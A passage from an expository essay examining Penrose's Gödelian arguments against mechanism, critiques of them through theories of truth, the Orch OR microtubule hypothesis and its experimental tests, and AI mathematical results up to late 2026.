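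Schwarz made a related argument about belief, and a commenter on his blog found a gap in it. A person might believe the ordinary-language claim that her mathematical beliefs are consistent without believing the enormous arithmetical sentence that encodes it. Schwarz accepted the point. The gap doesn't help Penrose, because G(F′) is also an enormous arithmetical sentence, and Penrose's mathematician has to be able to infer it from her trust in her own methods.

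### Noncomputable minds have the same problem

McCullough makes the same objection with a sentence much like Whiteley's about Lucas: "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." If all Penrose's unassailable beliefs are true, this sentence isn't one of them, so it is true. Penrose can follow this reasoning, so if he is also certain that all his unassailable beliefs are true, he will come to believe the sentence unassailably, which makes it false.

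McCullough admits that self-referential sentences deserve suspicion, but he shows that the problem can arise without one. Suppose scientists put a probe in a woman's brain that reads her answer to any yes-or-no question as soon as she forms a belief about it. A light marked "yes" or a light marked "no" then flashes to show her answer. The scientists ask her whether the "no" light will flash. If she believes it will, her answer is yes, so the "yes" light flashes and she is wrong. If she believes it won't, the "no" light flashes and she is also wrong.

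She can be right about everything she believes only if she forms no belief about this question. In that case, neither light flashes, and the correct answer is "no". Everyone else in the room can know this, but she can't work it out by thinking harder. If she reasons from the premise that her beliefs are always true, she will make a mistake. This is true whether or not her brain works like a computer.

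A similar example from mathematics is the theory we get by adding every true statement of arithmetic to the usual axioms of set theory. McCullough points out that this theory still can't prove its own consistency, even though no machine can list its axioms, because the language of set theory is rich enough to define which statements are the theory's theorems.

This creates a problem for Penrose, who expects science to explain the brain with noncomputable physics. Such a science might one day supply a formula that picks out exactly the statements an idealised mathematician would find unassailable. We could use that formula to construct a Gödel sentence for the mathematician and repeat the argument, even if no computer could evaluate it. McCullough concludes that Penrose's reasoning, if it worked, would rule out every mathematical theory of the mind. It would therefore support position D, that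 no science can explain awareness, instead of Penrose's own position C.

A careful mathematician could contradict herself by trusting methods that all seem obviously correct. McCullough imagines one who starts from Peano arithmetic and keeps adding Gödel sentences, automating more and more of the process as she goes. If she formalises all of her reasoning, including the step of declaring each new theory consistent, the resulting theory will prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. To avoid this, she must always leave some of her reasoning unformalised.

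### Limiting assertions to Π<sub>1</sub> sentences

Penrose thought it absurd that mathematicians can't trust their own methods of proof, since the purpose of a proof is to convince people of its conclusion. He proposed instead to limit what a reasoner that trusts its own methods may assert. Mathematicians already accept a similar limit in set theory, where they can reason safely about sets and sets of sets, but reach a contradiction if they assume there is a set of all sets.

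He set the limit at Π<sub>1</sub> sentences, which are claims that a particular computation never halts. He gave the example of a believer that asserts a Π<sub>1</sub> sentence if and only if the sentence is true. No computer could do this, but we can describe such a believer without contradiction. It may privately think about anything, including the fact that it asserts only truths. The sentence G from Chalmers's table isn't a Π<sub>1</sub> sentence for this believer, so the believer never asserts it and no paradox arises.

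The example shows that a believer can trust itself without contradiction. But this believer's trust has no effect on what it asserts. It asserts a Π<sub>1</sub> sentence because the sentence is true, not because it has inferred it from its own soundness. Penrose's argument requires the mathematician to make that inference.

The restriction also makes it hard to use the claim "I am F". Under the restriction, this means that F and I can establish the same Π<sub>1</sub> sentences. That claim is about what a person can prove, and it isn't a Π<sub>1</sub> sentence itself. Two steps of the argument then fail:

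- **Step 3.** The system F′ proves a statement exactly when F proves "if I am F, then" that statement. To know that F′ is sound, the mathematician has to trust what F proves about these conditionals. Her restricted trust covers only Π<sub>1</sub> sentences, and the conditionals aren't Π<sub>1</sub> sentences.
- **Step 6.** F has to prove the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′) is true". But F now has to match her only on Π<sub>1</sub> sentences, so it need not prove this one, and F′ need not prove G(F′).

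Stern finds that both steps fail even under a looser restriction that allows every sentence of arithmetic.

Penrose might answer that F′ should contain only the Π<sub>1</sub> sentences that the mathematician would assert on the assumption that she is F. His robots in *Shadows of the Mind* work roughly like this, since they may think about anything but only their assertions about Π<sub>1</sub> sentences count. G(F′) is a Π<sub>1</sub> sentence, so it qualifies. But restricting F′ in this way does not reduce how much she has to trust, because to conclude that G(F′) is true, she still has to trust all her reasoning from "I am F", including her reasoning about that reasoning.

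The restricted argument produces a real contradiction if she knows that she is F, because she could then assert G(F). But this establishes only the conclusion of Chalmers's version, which is compatible with mechanism.

Penrose is right that mathematicians trust proofs, and they can do so safely if they trust them one at a time. Artemov describes a principle that Peano arithmetic can prove about itself: for any particular proof *t* and statement A, if *t* is a proof of A, then A. A mathematician who checks a proof and accepts its conclusion needs only this principle. The contradictions come from the general claim that everything she could prove is true, which she seldom needs.

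### What happens when logicians repair the notion of truth

Step 3 relies on the claim that everything F′ proves is true. Some of what F′ proves is about truth and about what the mathematician can prove, so Penrose's argument needs notions of truth and provability that are type-free, meaning that they apply to sentences containing those same notions.

A type-free notion of truth leads to the liar paradox. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "λ is not true". If every sentence is equivalent to the claim that it is true, then λ is true exactly when it is not true. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro argued in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* (2003) that Penrose seems to rely on unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which would make his premises inconsistent. The usual ways of restricting these notions either make his reasoning invalid or require assumptions that a mechanist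 need not accept. Shapiro challenged opponents of mechanism to find a sound argument that doesn't use the unrestricted notions.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tested the argument in a system called DTK, which has type-free notions of truth and provability but avoids the paradoxes. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, explain that DTK separates determinate sentences, which are either true or false, from indeterminate ones such as λ. Every sentence of arithmetic is determinate. DTK allows the steps from A to "A is true" and from a proof of A to "the mind can prove A" only when A is determinate.

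Koellner found that Penrose's argument uses both moves on indeterminate sentences, so it is invalid in DTK. He also proved that Gödel's disjunction holds in the system but that neither half can be proved or refuted there, so mechanism remains open. Stronger principles about what the mind can prove don't change this, and Koellner gives reasons to think that other plausible theories of truth wouldn't either.

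Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, tried to rescue part of the argument. They interpret the two disputed sentences as only about arithmetic, which makes the sentences determinate and the argument's steps legitimate. This leads to a weaker conclusion, that if some formal system matches the mind on every statement of arithmetic, then the mind knows at least one truth outside arithmetic that this system can't derive.

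Corradini and Galvan take this to show that mind and machine differ. But the vocabulary that DTK adds to the language of arithmetic concerns truth, determinateness and what the mind can know, so the extra truth is a statement about these, not a theorem that number theorists have been looking for. They also accept that a machine might equal the mind in arithmetic, or even prove arithmetical statements that people can't, though people could then never know that the machine was consistent. Their result doesn't establish the mathematical superiority that Penrose claimed.

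Stern asked whether any consistent theory of truth would make Penrose's own steps work. He went through the argument line by line and listed the principles it requires. Three of them concern truth alone:

- If A, then A is true.
- If A is true, and "A implies C" is true, then C is true.
- A sentence of arithmetic is true exactly when what it states is the case.

Each principle looks harmless alone, but together they are inconsistent because the first two also apply to sentences like λ. Stern then restricted the first principle to sentences that don't contain the word "true" and set similar limits on what the mind can prove, but the principles were still inconsistent. He concluded that Penrose's argument is incoherent because it depends on a naive notion of truth or provability.

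### A proof that works for the wrong reason

Stern also found a different argument against mechanism that is technically sound. Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?*, uses a well-known theory of truth called KF, after Saul Kripke and Feferman. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that I am F, and that F uses ordinary logic. Ordinary logic proves "A or not A" for every sentence A, so F proves "λ or not λ".
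2. Everything I can prove is true, so "λ or not λ" is true.
3. In KF, an "or" sentence is true only if one of its halves is true. So either λ is true or "not λ" is true.
4. λ can't be true, because if it were, then what it states would hold, and it would not be true.
5. "Not λ" can't be true either. If it were, λ would be false to the facts, so λ would be true after all, which step 4 rules out.
6. So I am not F.

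The conclusion follows only because of an odd feature of KF. The theory uses ordinary logic, so it proves "λ or not λ", but it also proves that this sentence is not true. Stern calls this feature pathological and doesn't find the argument convincing. KF also can't prove that the argument's conclusion is true. Tim Maudlin, who defends KF, allows people to assert some sentences that aren't true, so on his view we could assert that the mind is not a machine, but not that this claim is true.

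The argument also has the same fault as Penrose's, since it never uses the fact that F is a formal system whose theorems a machine could list. The same contradiction follows in KF for any mind that accepts "λ or not λ" and proves only true statements, even if no computer could imitate that mind. The argument is about whether ordinary logic applies to the liar sentence, not about machines in particular.

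According to the logician Hao Wang, Gödel thought that resolving the paradoxes about notions such as provability would lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. Nobody has found a resolution that convincingly leads to such a proof. Koellner admits that nobody can survey every possible type-free theory of truth, so a better one might still revive Penrose's argument. After reviewing work by Per Lindström, Shapiro, Koellner and others, Stern thinks that the options are running out and that opponents of mechanism may need an argument that doesn't use Gödel's theorems.

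As it stands, the second argument gives us no reason to reject mechanism. Penrose himself regarded the simpler argument as his real Gödelian reason for rejecting it. That argument depends on mathematicians being able to recognise that their own methods are sound.

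## Penrose's proposal for noncomputable physics in the brain

Even if the Gödel arguments worked, they would not explain how a brain made of ordinary atoms could do something that no computation can. In the second half of *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose looked for the answer in the unsolved problem of how to reconcile quantum theory with gravity. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he developed this idea into a theory of where in the brain consciousness occurs.

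### Why Penrose needs new physics

A computer can calculate the planets' orbits from Newton's laws as accurately as we like, and the other known laws of physics appear to be computable too. Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, points out that a digital computer could in principle simulate every particle in Penrose's brain according to quantum theory. Some quantum events are random, so the computer couldn't predict exactly what Penrose would do. But it could calculate the probability of each outcome and pick outcomes at random using those probabilities, and the simulated brain would then behave as the real one might have.

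A quantum computer would have the same limit. It stores information in qubits, each of which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing *n* qubits takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers. An ordinary computer can easily keep track of the 8 numbers for 3 qubits, but for 300 qubits it would need about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Quantum computers can therefore be much faster at some tasks, such as factoring large numbers. But a Turing machine with unlimited time and memory would get the same answers, and neither machine can compute the halting function.

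Penrose therefore needs an undiscovered and very strange physical law. He accepts that Gödel's reasoning also applies to Turing's O-machines, which have the halting function built in. By his own argument, a brain that worked like an O-machine would still fall short of human understanding. So would a brain that could answer halting questions about O-machines, and so on up a long hierarchy.

### Collapse by gravity

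Quantum theory has two rules for how things change. Normally a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of being here and being there, which develops smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation. When somebody measures the particle's position, the superposition collapses and the particle turns up in one place, apparently at random. Physicists disagree about what collapse is. Penrose thinks it is a real event that happens without any observer, and he calls it objective reduction. He argues as follows:

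1. When an object is in a superposition of two places, its mass is in two places.
2. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, mass curves space and time. The superposition therefore contains two spacetimes with different shapes.
3. There is no exact way to match up the points and times of one spacetime with those of the other. Penrose concludes that the superposition is unstable and decays, much as a radioactive nucleus does.
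4. The more the two spacetimes differ, the sooner it decays. On average it lasts for a time

$$t = \frac{\hbar}{E_G}$$

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E<sub>G</sub> is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For a rigid object, E<sub>G</sub> is the energy needed to pull two copies of it apart against their own gravity, from the same place to the two places in the superposition. Conventions differ by a constant factor. The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi had reached the same formula independently, and Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, write the energy as

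$$E_G = \frac{G}{2} \int\!\!\int \frac{\delta\rho(\mathbf{r})\,\delta\rho(\mathbf{r}')}{|\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{r}'|}\, d^3r\, d^3r'$$

where G is Newton's gravitational constant and δρ is the difference in density between the two arrangements at each point.

Suppose E<sub>G</sub> is 2.6 × 10<sup>−14</sup> electronvolts (eV). Since ħ is 6.6 × 10<sup>−16</sup> eV seconds, the superposition lasts

$$t = \frac{6.6 \times 10^{-16}}{2.6 \times 10^{-14}} \approx 0.025 \text{ seconds.}$$

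This energy is about a trillion times smaller than the typical heat energy of one molecule in the body. Penrose thinks that gravity changes the rules of quantum theory, and that this determines how long superpositions last. He isn't suggesting that gravity pushes parts of the brain around.

### Hameroff's microtubules

Ordinary nerve signals seemed too large and too exposed to their surroundings for this process. Hameroff suggested microtubules, which are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres across that form part of a cell's internal scaffolding. They are made of a protein called tubulin, which can switch between shapes. According to the theory, called orchestrated objective reduction, many tubulins enter a superposition of shapes together, and a moment of conscious experience occurs when gravity makes the superposition collapse.

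Because E<sub>G</sub> grows with the number of tubulins, a shorter collapse time requires more of them. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński give the number needed for a collapse time of half a second. McQueen's *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (2023) reports Penrose and Hameroff's number for 25 milliseconds, a time they chose to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second. In 2014 they began to use much shorter times, and Ma and Wang's *Quantum theories of consciousness* (2026) gives the number for one of these.

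| Collapse time | E<sub>G</sub> required | Tubulins in superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1.3 × 10<sup>−15</sup> eV | about 10<sup>9</sup> |
| 0.025 seconds | 2.6 × 10<sup>−14</sup> eV | about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| 10<sup>−7</sup> seconds | 6.6 × 10<sup>−9</sup> eV | about 10<sup>15</sup> |

Penrose and Hameroff estimated that the superposition in the second row would extend over about 20,000 neurons. The one in the third row would include about one in every 10,000 tubulins in the whole brain.

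Cells outside the brain also contain microtubules, so critics asked why organs such as the liver aren't conscious. Penrose answered that the microtubules in neurons are more numerous and more stable, and that they lie parallel to one another instead of spreading out from the cell's centre. Critics also pointed to colchicine, a gout drug that breaks up microtubules without affecting patients' minds. Penrose replied that very little of the drug reaches the brain, and that animals given it directly in the brain develop a kind of dementia. Both answers are reasonable, but they support only the possibility that microtubules play a role in consciousness.

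### The missing derivation

Nothing in the proposal so far is noncomputable, because a computer can use the formula to calculate the time of a collapse. Penrose proposed that the noncomputable part is which of the superposed states results from the collapse. The outcome of a single collapse across thousands of neurons might alter the strength of many synapses (the connections between neurons) at once and so affect what a person thinks.

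No one has derived this noncomputability from the physics. Penrose gave some reasons for expecting a full theory of quantum gravity to be noncomputable, but he called them "admittedly far from conclusive". A proposal by Diósi and three other physicists, which he considered extremely close to his own, makes the outcomes purely random.

Penrose and Hameroff also have no mechanism by which noncomputable outcomes would produce mathematical insight. If someone tossed a coin forever, the probability that any program could print the whole sequence of heads and tails would be zero, but the coin wouldn't help anyone decide whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. To help a mathematician, the collapses in her brain would have to depend on which mathematical statements are true, and change her synapses so that she came to believe those statements.

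These are the weakest parts of the proposal, and no experiment has tested either of them. Penrose admitted that we can't tell by observation alone whether nature is computable or whether it is deterministic. Physicists would have to confirm a theory in other ways and then prove mathematically that it was noncomputable. That is sensible, but it requires a theory, and he acknowledged that nobody has found one.

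### Maudlin's objection

Maudlin argues that Gödel's theorem has no bearing on physics. The evidence for a physical theory is where things are and how they move, including a mathematician's fingers on a keyboard. The theorem would count against known physics only if mathematicians could make some movement that computable physics can't produce. But Penrose could understand only a finite number of questions in his lifetime, so a computer could in principle store all his answers and type exactly what he would.

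Penrose was tempted to reply just "be reasonable!", but his fuller reply is a good one. Astronomers' observations of the planets are also finite, and a long enough list could reproduce them without any law of gravity, but nobody thinks this makes it impossible to learn physics from observations. A stored list of answers to mathematical questions would also have to be exponentially larger than anything in a human brain, and whoever filled in the correct answers would need to understand mathematics.

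Maudlin's other objection, which Searle shares, is more damaging. Even if mathematicians don't reason by an algorithm they could know to be sound, it doesn't follow that a computer couldn't simulate their brains. Maudlin thinks the word "computational" hides this gap, because Penrose uses it both for things that perform computations and for things that a computer can simulate.

Like Chalmers, Maudlin argues that Penrose couldn't check whether a simulation of his own brain was sound. He adds that someone with a far larger brain might be able to, but would learn nothing from this about the program that simulates their own brain.

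Gödel's theorem could have consequences for physics if people could reliably recognise more Π<sub>1</sub> truths than any sound machine, because no computable process would explain that ability. Maudlin is right that Penrose hasn't shown that people can do this. Penrose also said that physics needs a new theory of collapse whatever the truth about minds. If he is right, that is a reason to look for objective reduction, but it doesn't support the idea that the outcomes of collapse are noncomputable.

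### Chalmers's objection

Penrose rejects strong AI partly because he finds it hard to see why carrying out a computation should produce any inner life. Chalmers replies that it is just as hard to see why quantum processes in microtubules should. Noncomputable physics might help to explain human behaviour if that behaviour turned out to be noncomputable, but it would leave awareness as mysterious as before.

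Penrose did not claim to have solved this problem. He expected a revolution in physics at least as large as the shift from Newton to Einstein, and thought the resulting theory might be so different from today's that minds would no longer seem out of place in it.

This reply expresses a hope that one could equally have about a future theory of computation. Thirty years later, Ma and Wang find that the theory still has no rule connecting particular collapses with particular experiences, such as seeing red. *Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness* (2025) adds that if collapses produce consciousness, then consciousness doesn't cause the collapses and has no effect on anything. This would conflict with Penrose's view that conscious understanding affects what mathematicians write. He could avoid the conflict by saying that the experience and the collapse are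 the same event, but he would then have to explain why.

### Can superpositions last in a warm brain?

Gravity can cause the collapse only if the superposition lasts long enough. Stray particles usually destroy a superposition much sooner, because a molecule that bounces off an object carries away information about where the object is. This process is called decoherence.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how long superpositions would last in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that is both firing and not firing has about a million ions on both sides at once. Collisions with other ions and with water would end this superposition in about 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds. He also considered an electrical disturbance in two places at once along a microtubule, and found that the nearest ion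 alone would end the superposition in about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds. Both times are far shorter than a thought, which takes between a hundredth of a second and a second.

Hagan and colleagues, including Hameroff, agreed about neurons but objected that Tegmark had tested the wrong model of microtubules. In their theory, the superposition is between shapes of tubulin, and the atomic nuclei are displaced by only about their own width, some ten million times less than the 24 nm Tegmark used. They also treated tubulin's charges as mostly cancelling out and allowed for water's weakening of electrical forces. They calculated that the superposition would last 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds. This could rise to between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds, by their calculation, if a gel forms around bundles of microtubules and keeps other particles away.

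They were right that an estimate should use the theory's own assumptions. But without the gel, their figure is still at least 250 times too short for a collapse after 25 milliseconds. Estimates also vary with the model. *Quantum Models of Mind* gives 10<sup>−9</sup> seconds for one kind of interaction with the surroundings and 10<sup>−16</sup> for another. Penrose and Hameroff later chose a collapse time of 10<sup>−7</sup> seconds, so the superposition doesn't have to last as long. However, about 50,000 times as many tubulins then have to be in superposition together, and nobody has shown how a superposition could spread from one neuron to the next.

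### The Gran Sasso experiment

A direct test of whether gravity causes collapse would be to put something fairly heavy in two places at once and measure how long the superposition lasts. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues calculate in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021) that the superposition of a mirror with a mass of 10<sup>−12</sup> kg should collapse after 0.002 to 0.013 seconds. The large molecules that physicists had put into superpositions by then were about 100 billion times lighter.

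The team instead looked for a side effect of collapse. In Diósi's version of the theory, collapse gives every particle tiny random kicks, which make charged particles give off faint radiation. The amount depends on R<sub>0</sub>, the size of the region over which the theory spreads the mass of each nucleus. (It spreads the mass because E<sub>G</sub> would be infinite if the mass were all at one point.) Halving R<sub>0</sub> makes the radiation eight times stronger. Penrose sets R<sub>0</sub> to the natural spread in a nucleus's position, which is about 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> metres in a cold germanium crystal.

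The researchers put a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where the rock blocks nearly all cosmic rays, and collected data for about 62 days. According to their formula for the signal, Penrose's value of R<sub>0</sub> should have produced

$$\frac{1.8 \times 10^{-29}}{(5 \times 10^{-12})^3} \approx 144{,}000 \text{ events.}$$

They counted 576, compared with the 506 they expected from ordinary radioactivity, and concluded that R<sub>0</sub> must be more than 5.4 × 10<sup>−11</sup> metres, about eleven times Penrose's value. In 2026 the XENONnT dark-matter detector raised this limit to 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres.

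These results rule out the combination of Diósi's random kicks and Penrose's value of R<sub>0</sub>. Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and other members of the Gran Sasso team, stress that the results do not test the collapse time ħ/E<sub>G</sub> itself. Diósi's version is still possible if R<sub>0</sub> is large enough, but then it cannot explain consciousness. A larger R<sub>0</sub> means a smaller E<sub>G</sub> for each tubulin, and McQueen reports a calculation that a collapse within 25 milliseconds would require 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> tubulins, whereas the brain has about 10<sup>19</sup>.

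McQueen accepts this but points out that Penrose and Hameroff never held that version. In Penrose's version, a collapse acts backwards in time, so the particle was always in roughly one place. It therefore gets no sudden kick and gives off no radiation. McQueen admits that this idea still lacks exact mathematics. Because Penrose's version makes no prediction about radiation, these searches neither rule it out nor support it.

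### Anaesthetised rats

If consciousness depends on microtubules, anaesthetics might work by disturbing them, and a drug that stabilises them might make animals harder to anaesthetise. Khan, Huang and colleagues tested this on eight male rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024). They measured how long each rat breathed the anaesthetic isoflurane before it could no longer turn over within 30 seconds of being placed on its back. After an injection of epothilone B, a cancer drug that reaches the brain, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average. Seven of the eight took longer, and the people measuring didn't know which injections contained the drug.

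The main weakness is that every rat had its drug sessions after its control sessions, so the rats might have become used to isoflurane. The team's most cautious estimate of this effect was 40 seconds, and they argued that it couldn't account for a delay of 69. But when they left out eight extreme measurements, the 95% confidence interval for the delay was 13 to 43 seconds, so 40 seconds of tolerance could account for nearly all of it. Four other rats that never received the drug also took 69 seconds longer after about 70 days of repeated sessions. However, the 40-second estimate was uncertain, and those four rats showed no build-up of tolerance between sessions two days apart, the spacing used after the drug. A group of rats on the same schedule without the drug would have shown whether tolerance explained the delay.

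Later work in mice makes the basic finding more credible. Ma and Wang say this work broadly replicated the effect with other drugs that act on microtubules, but they still call for larger studies by independent laboratories. *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that did the rat study, describes the mouse results as a dramatic confirmation.

All these experiments test whether microtubules play a part in anaesthesia, not whether anything in a microtubule is in a superposition, because the drug might act on microtubules without any quantum effect. Microtubules carry materials around neurons, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that disrupting this transport could weaken signals between cells. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* argues that decades of research on other targets have produced no unified explanation of anaesthesia.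 But there may not be a single explanation, and studies of mice with altered receptors suggest that isoflurane works partly through a receptor that quietens neurons.

### Quantum effects in isolated microtubules

Other experiments do look for quantum effects. When ultraviolet light strikes microtubules in a test tube, the energy passes between molecules of tryptophan, one of the building blocks of tubulin. Ma and Wang report that the energy travelled about 6.6 nm and lasted about 10<sup>−8</sup> seconds, and that ordinary hopping between molecules doesn't easily explain this. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane shortened the distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nm.

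This is evidence that microtubules can have quantum properties at ordinary temperatures, which many sceptics doubted. But the energy travelled less than the length of one tubulin, about 8 nm, while the theory needs billions of tubulins in superposition across thousands of neurons. The experiments also concern the energy of electrons, whereas Penrose's collapse requires a mass to be in two places. Ma and Wang conclude that it remains highly uncertain whether living neurons could meet his condition for collapse.

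### What the proposal would mean for AI

If the whole proposal were true, no program running on a digital computer could match human understanding. The same limit would apply to language models of any size, which run on digital computers, and to quantum computers that follow standard quantum theory. But the limit would come from the computer's physics, which other artificial devices might not share. Engineers who knew the missing law might be able to build a device whose quantum states collapsed in the same way as those in a brain.

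If Penrose were right that consciousness occurs when gravity collapses superpositions in microtubules, but the outcomes were random, Searle's position, B, would be correct, because a digital computer with a source of random numbers could imitate everything a person does without being aware of anything. What AI can do would be limited only if the outcomes were noncomputable and also corresponded to mathematical truth, so better evidence for quantum effects in the brain would not by itself be a reason to expect such a limit.

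## What machine mathematics shows about Penrose's claim

Penrose argued that no machine can match an idealised mathematician, even in principle. He also expected real machines to show a lack of understanding that people would notice. The first claim rests on Gödel's theorem, and no finite list of achievements could refute it. The second is a prediction about what programs actually do, so we can compare it with the record up to late 2026.

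### Chess positions that programs misjudged

Penrose took several of his examples from chess. According to a review in the mathematics magazine Plus, *Shadows of the Mind* describes how the chess computer Deep Thought failed to appreciate what a barrier of pawns meant. It could have drawn by keeping the barrier closed and moving its king around behind it. Instead it captured a rook with one of the pawns, which opened the barrier and lost the game.

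In 2017, the new Penrose Institute published a similar position as a challenge. White has only a king and four pawns, and Black is ahead by a queen, two rooks, three bishops and a pawn. But Black's pieces block one another, and only the bishops can move. All three bishops are on dark squares, so White can safely keep moving the king between light squares. After 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, the game is a draw.

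Chess programs rated the position as hopeless for White. Doggers, in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?*, reported that after five minutes Stockfish 8 still rated White the equivalent of 28 pawns behind. He also quoted Penrose's view that the human mind can achieve things "even the most powerful supercomputer cannot".

A program can misjudge a position and still play it correctly. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) pointed out that White only has to avoid two mistakes, capturing a rook and advancing one pawn, so programs would hold the draw anyway. Penrose later accepted this. Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020) quotes his explanation that the programs played correctly and drew, although they rated the position as a likely win for Black. Only some programs set to a low skill level went wrong. Playing Black, they refused to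 repeat moves, gave up their bishops one by one and eventually lost. Deep Thought's blunder is therefore a better example for Penrose, because the program's lack of understanding affected its play.

Google DeepMind later investigated why such positions are hard for AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested it on 53 puzzles, including Penrose's positions and other fortresses, in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. They then let AlphaZero start some of its practice games from puzzle positions, without telling it the solutions.

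| Positions used for practice | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary games only | 3.64% |
| The puzzles themselves | 96.23% |
| The puzzles themselves, with more exploration and a change to the 50-move counter | 100% |
| A random selection of the puzzles, tested on the rest | 88.24% |
| One Penrose position, tested on another | 11.76% |

Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the puzzles pose no "fundamental or incomputable problem". AlphaZero did badly because the puzzles were unlike anything in its earlier games. The last row still gives Penrose some support, since a person who understood why one fortress holds would probably recognise another. Panigrahy and Sharan noted in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) that many advanced chess programs still struggled to evaluate positions that human experts find fairly easy, and they blamed the programs' narrow design.

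Chess puzzles cannot support Penrose's claim that machines are unable, even in principle, to match human understanding. Chess has a finite number of positions, so a large enough computer could work out the right result for every one. The puzzles can show only that particular programs lack an insight that people have.

### Open problems solved in 2026

Mathematics is a better test, because Penrose's argument is about mathematicians. One result concerns a question the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If we place *n* points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a rescaled grid does slightly better. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than that, meaning that for any fixed exponent above 1, the number of pairs would be smaller than *n* raised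 to that exponent once *n* is large enough.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The proof constructs arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Erdős's grid is based on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory, a field that few people had expected to help with this question. People chose the problems, checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Smithsonian's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports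 that OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning and a proof rewritten by mathematicians, not the original output.

In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman attributed part of the success to AI systems' ability to keep trying unpromising approaches for longer than mathematicians "without getting overwhelmed". This may explain why nobody had found the construction before, but trial and error alone is unlikely to have picked out the right number systems.

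Three other results of 2026 divided the work differently:

- **Navier–Stokes.** In September, OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In November, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports, Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced a stronger result.
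- **The Jacobian conjecture.** This was a long-standing conjecture about when one polynomial map can reverse another. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that it is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that people can check the example very quickly, but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it.
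- **Fermat's last theorem.** Andrew Wiles had already proved this theorem in the 1990s. Anthropic's achievement was the first complete proof that a computer could check. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the important zeros of a certain function, the zeta function, lie on a single line. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis doesn't look like a statement about a computation that never halts, but the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is equivalent to this one about every positive whole number *n*:

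$$\sigma(n) \le H_n + e^{H_n} \ln H_n$$

Here σ(*n*) is the sum of the numbers that divide *n*, and H<sub>*n*</sub> is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. For *n* = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.3. A program could test each number in turn and halt at the first exception, so the Riemann hypothesis is a Π<sub>1</sub> sentence, the kind of statement that Penrose's argument is about.

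Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had worked on with Claude, on 20 November 2026. He released it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day after running several independent checkers.

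According to Alpöge's note, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge saw that two quite different ideas worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided the project to the matching situation for the real problem. From then on, Claude "far outpaced" him. The argument uses a chain of operations called theta lifts to add up a quantity related to the primes, as far as some number *X*. Claude, for example, suggested making the chain √*X* steps long, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

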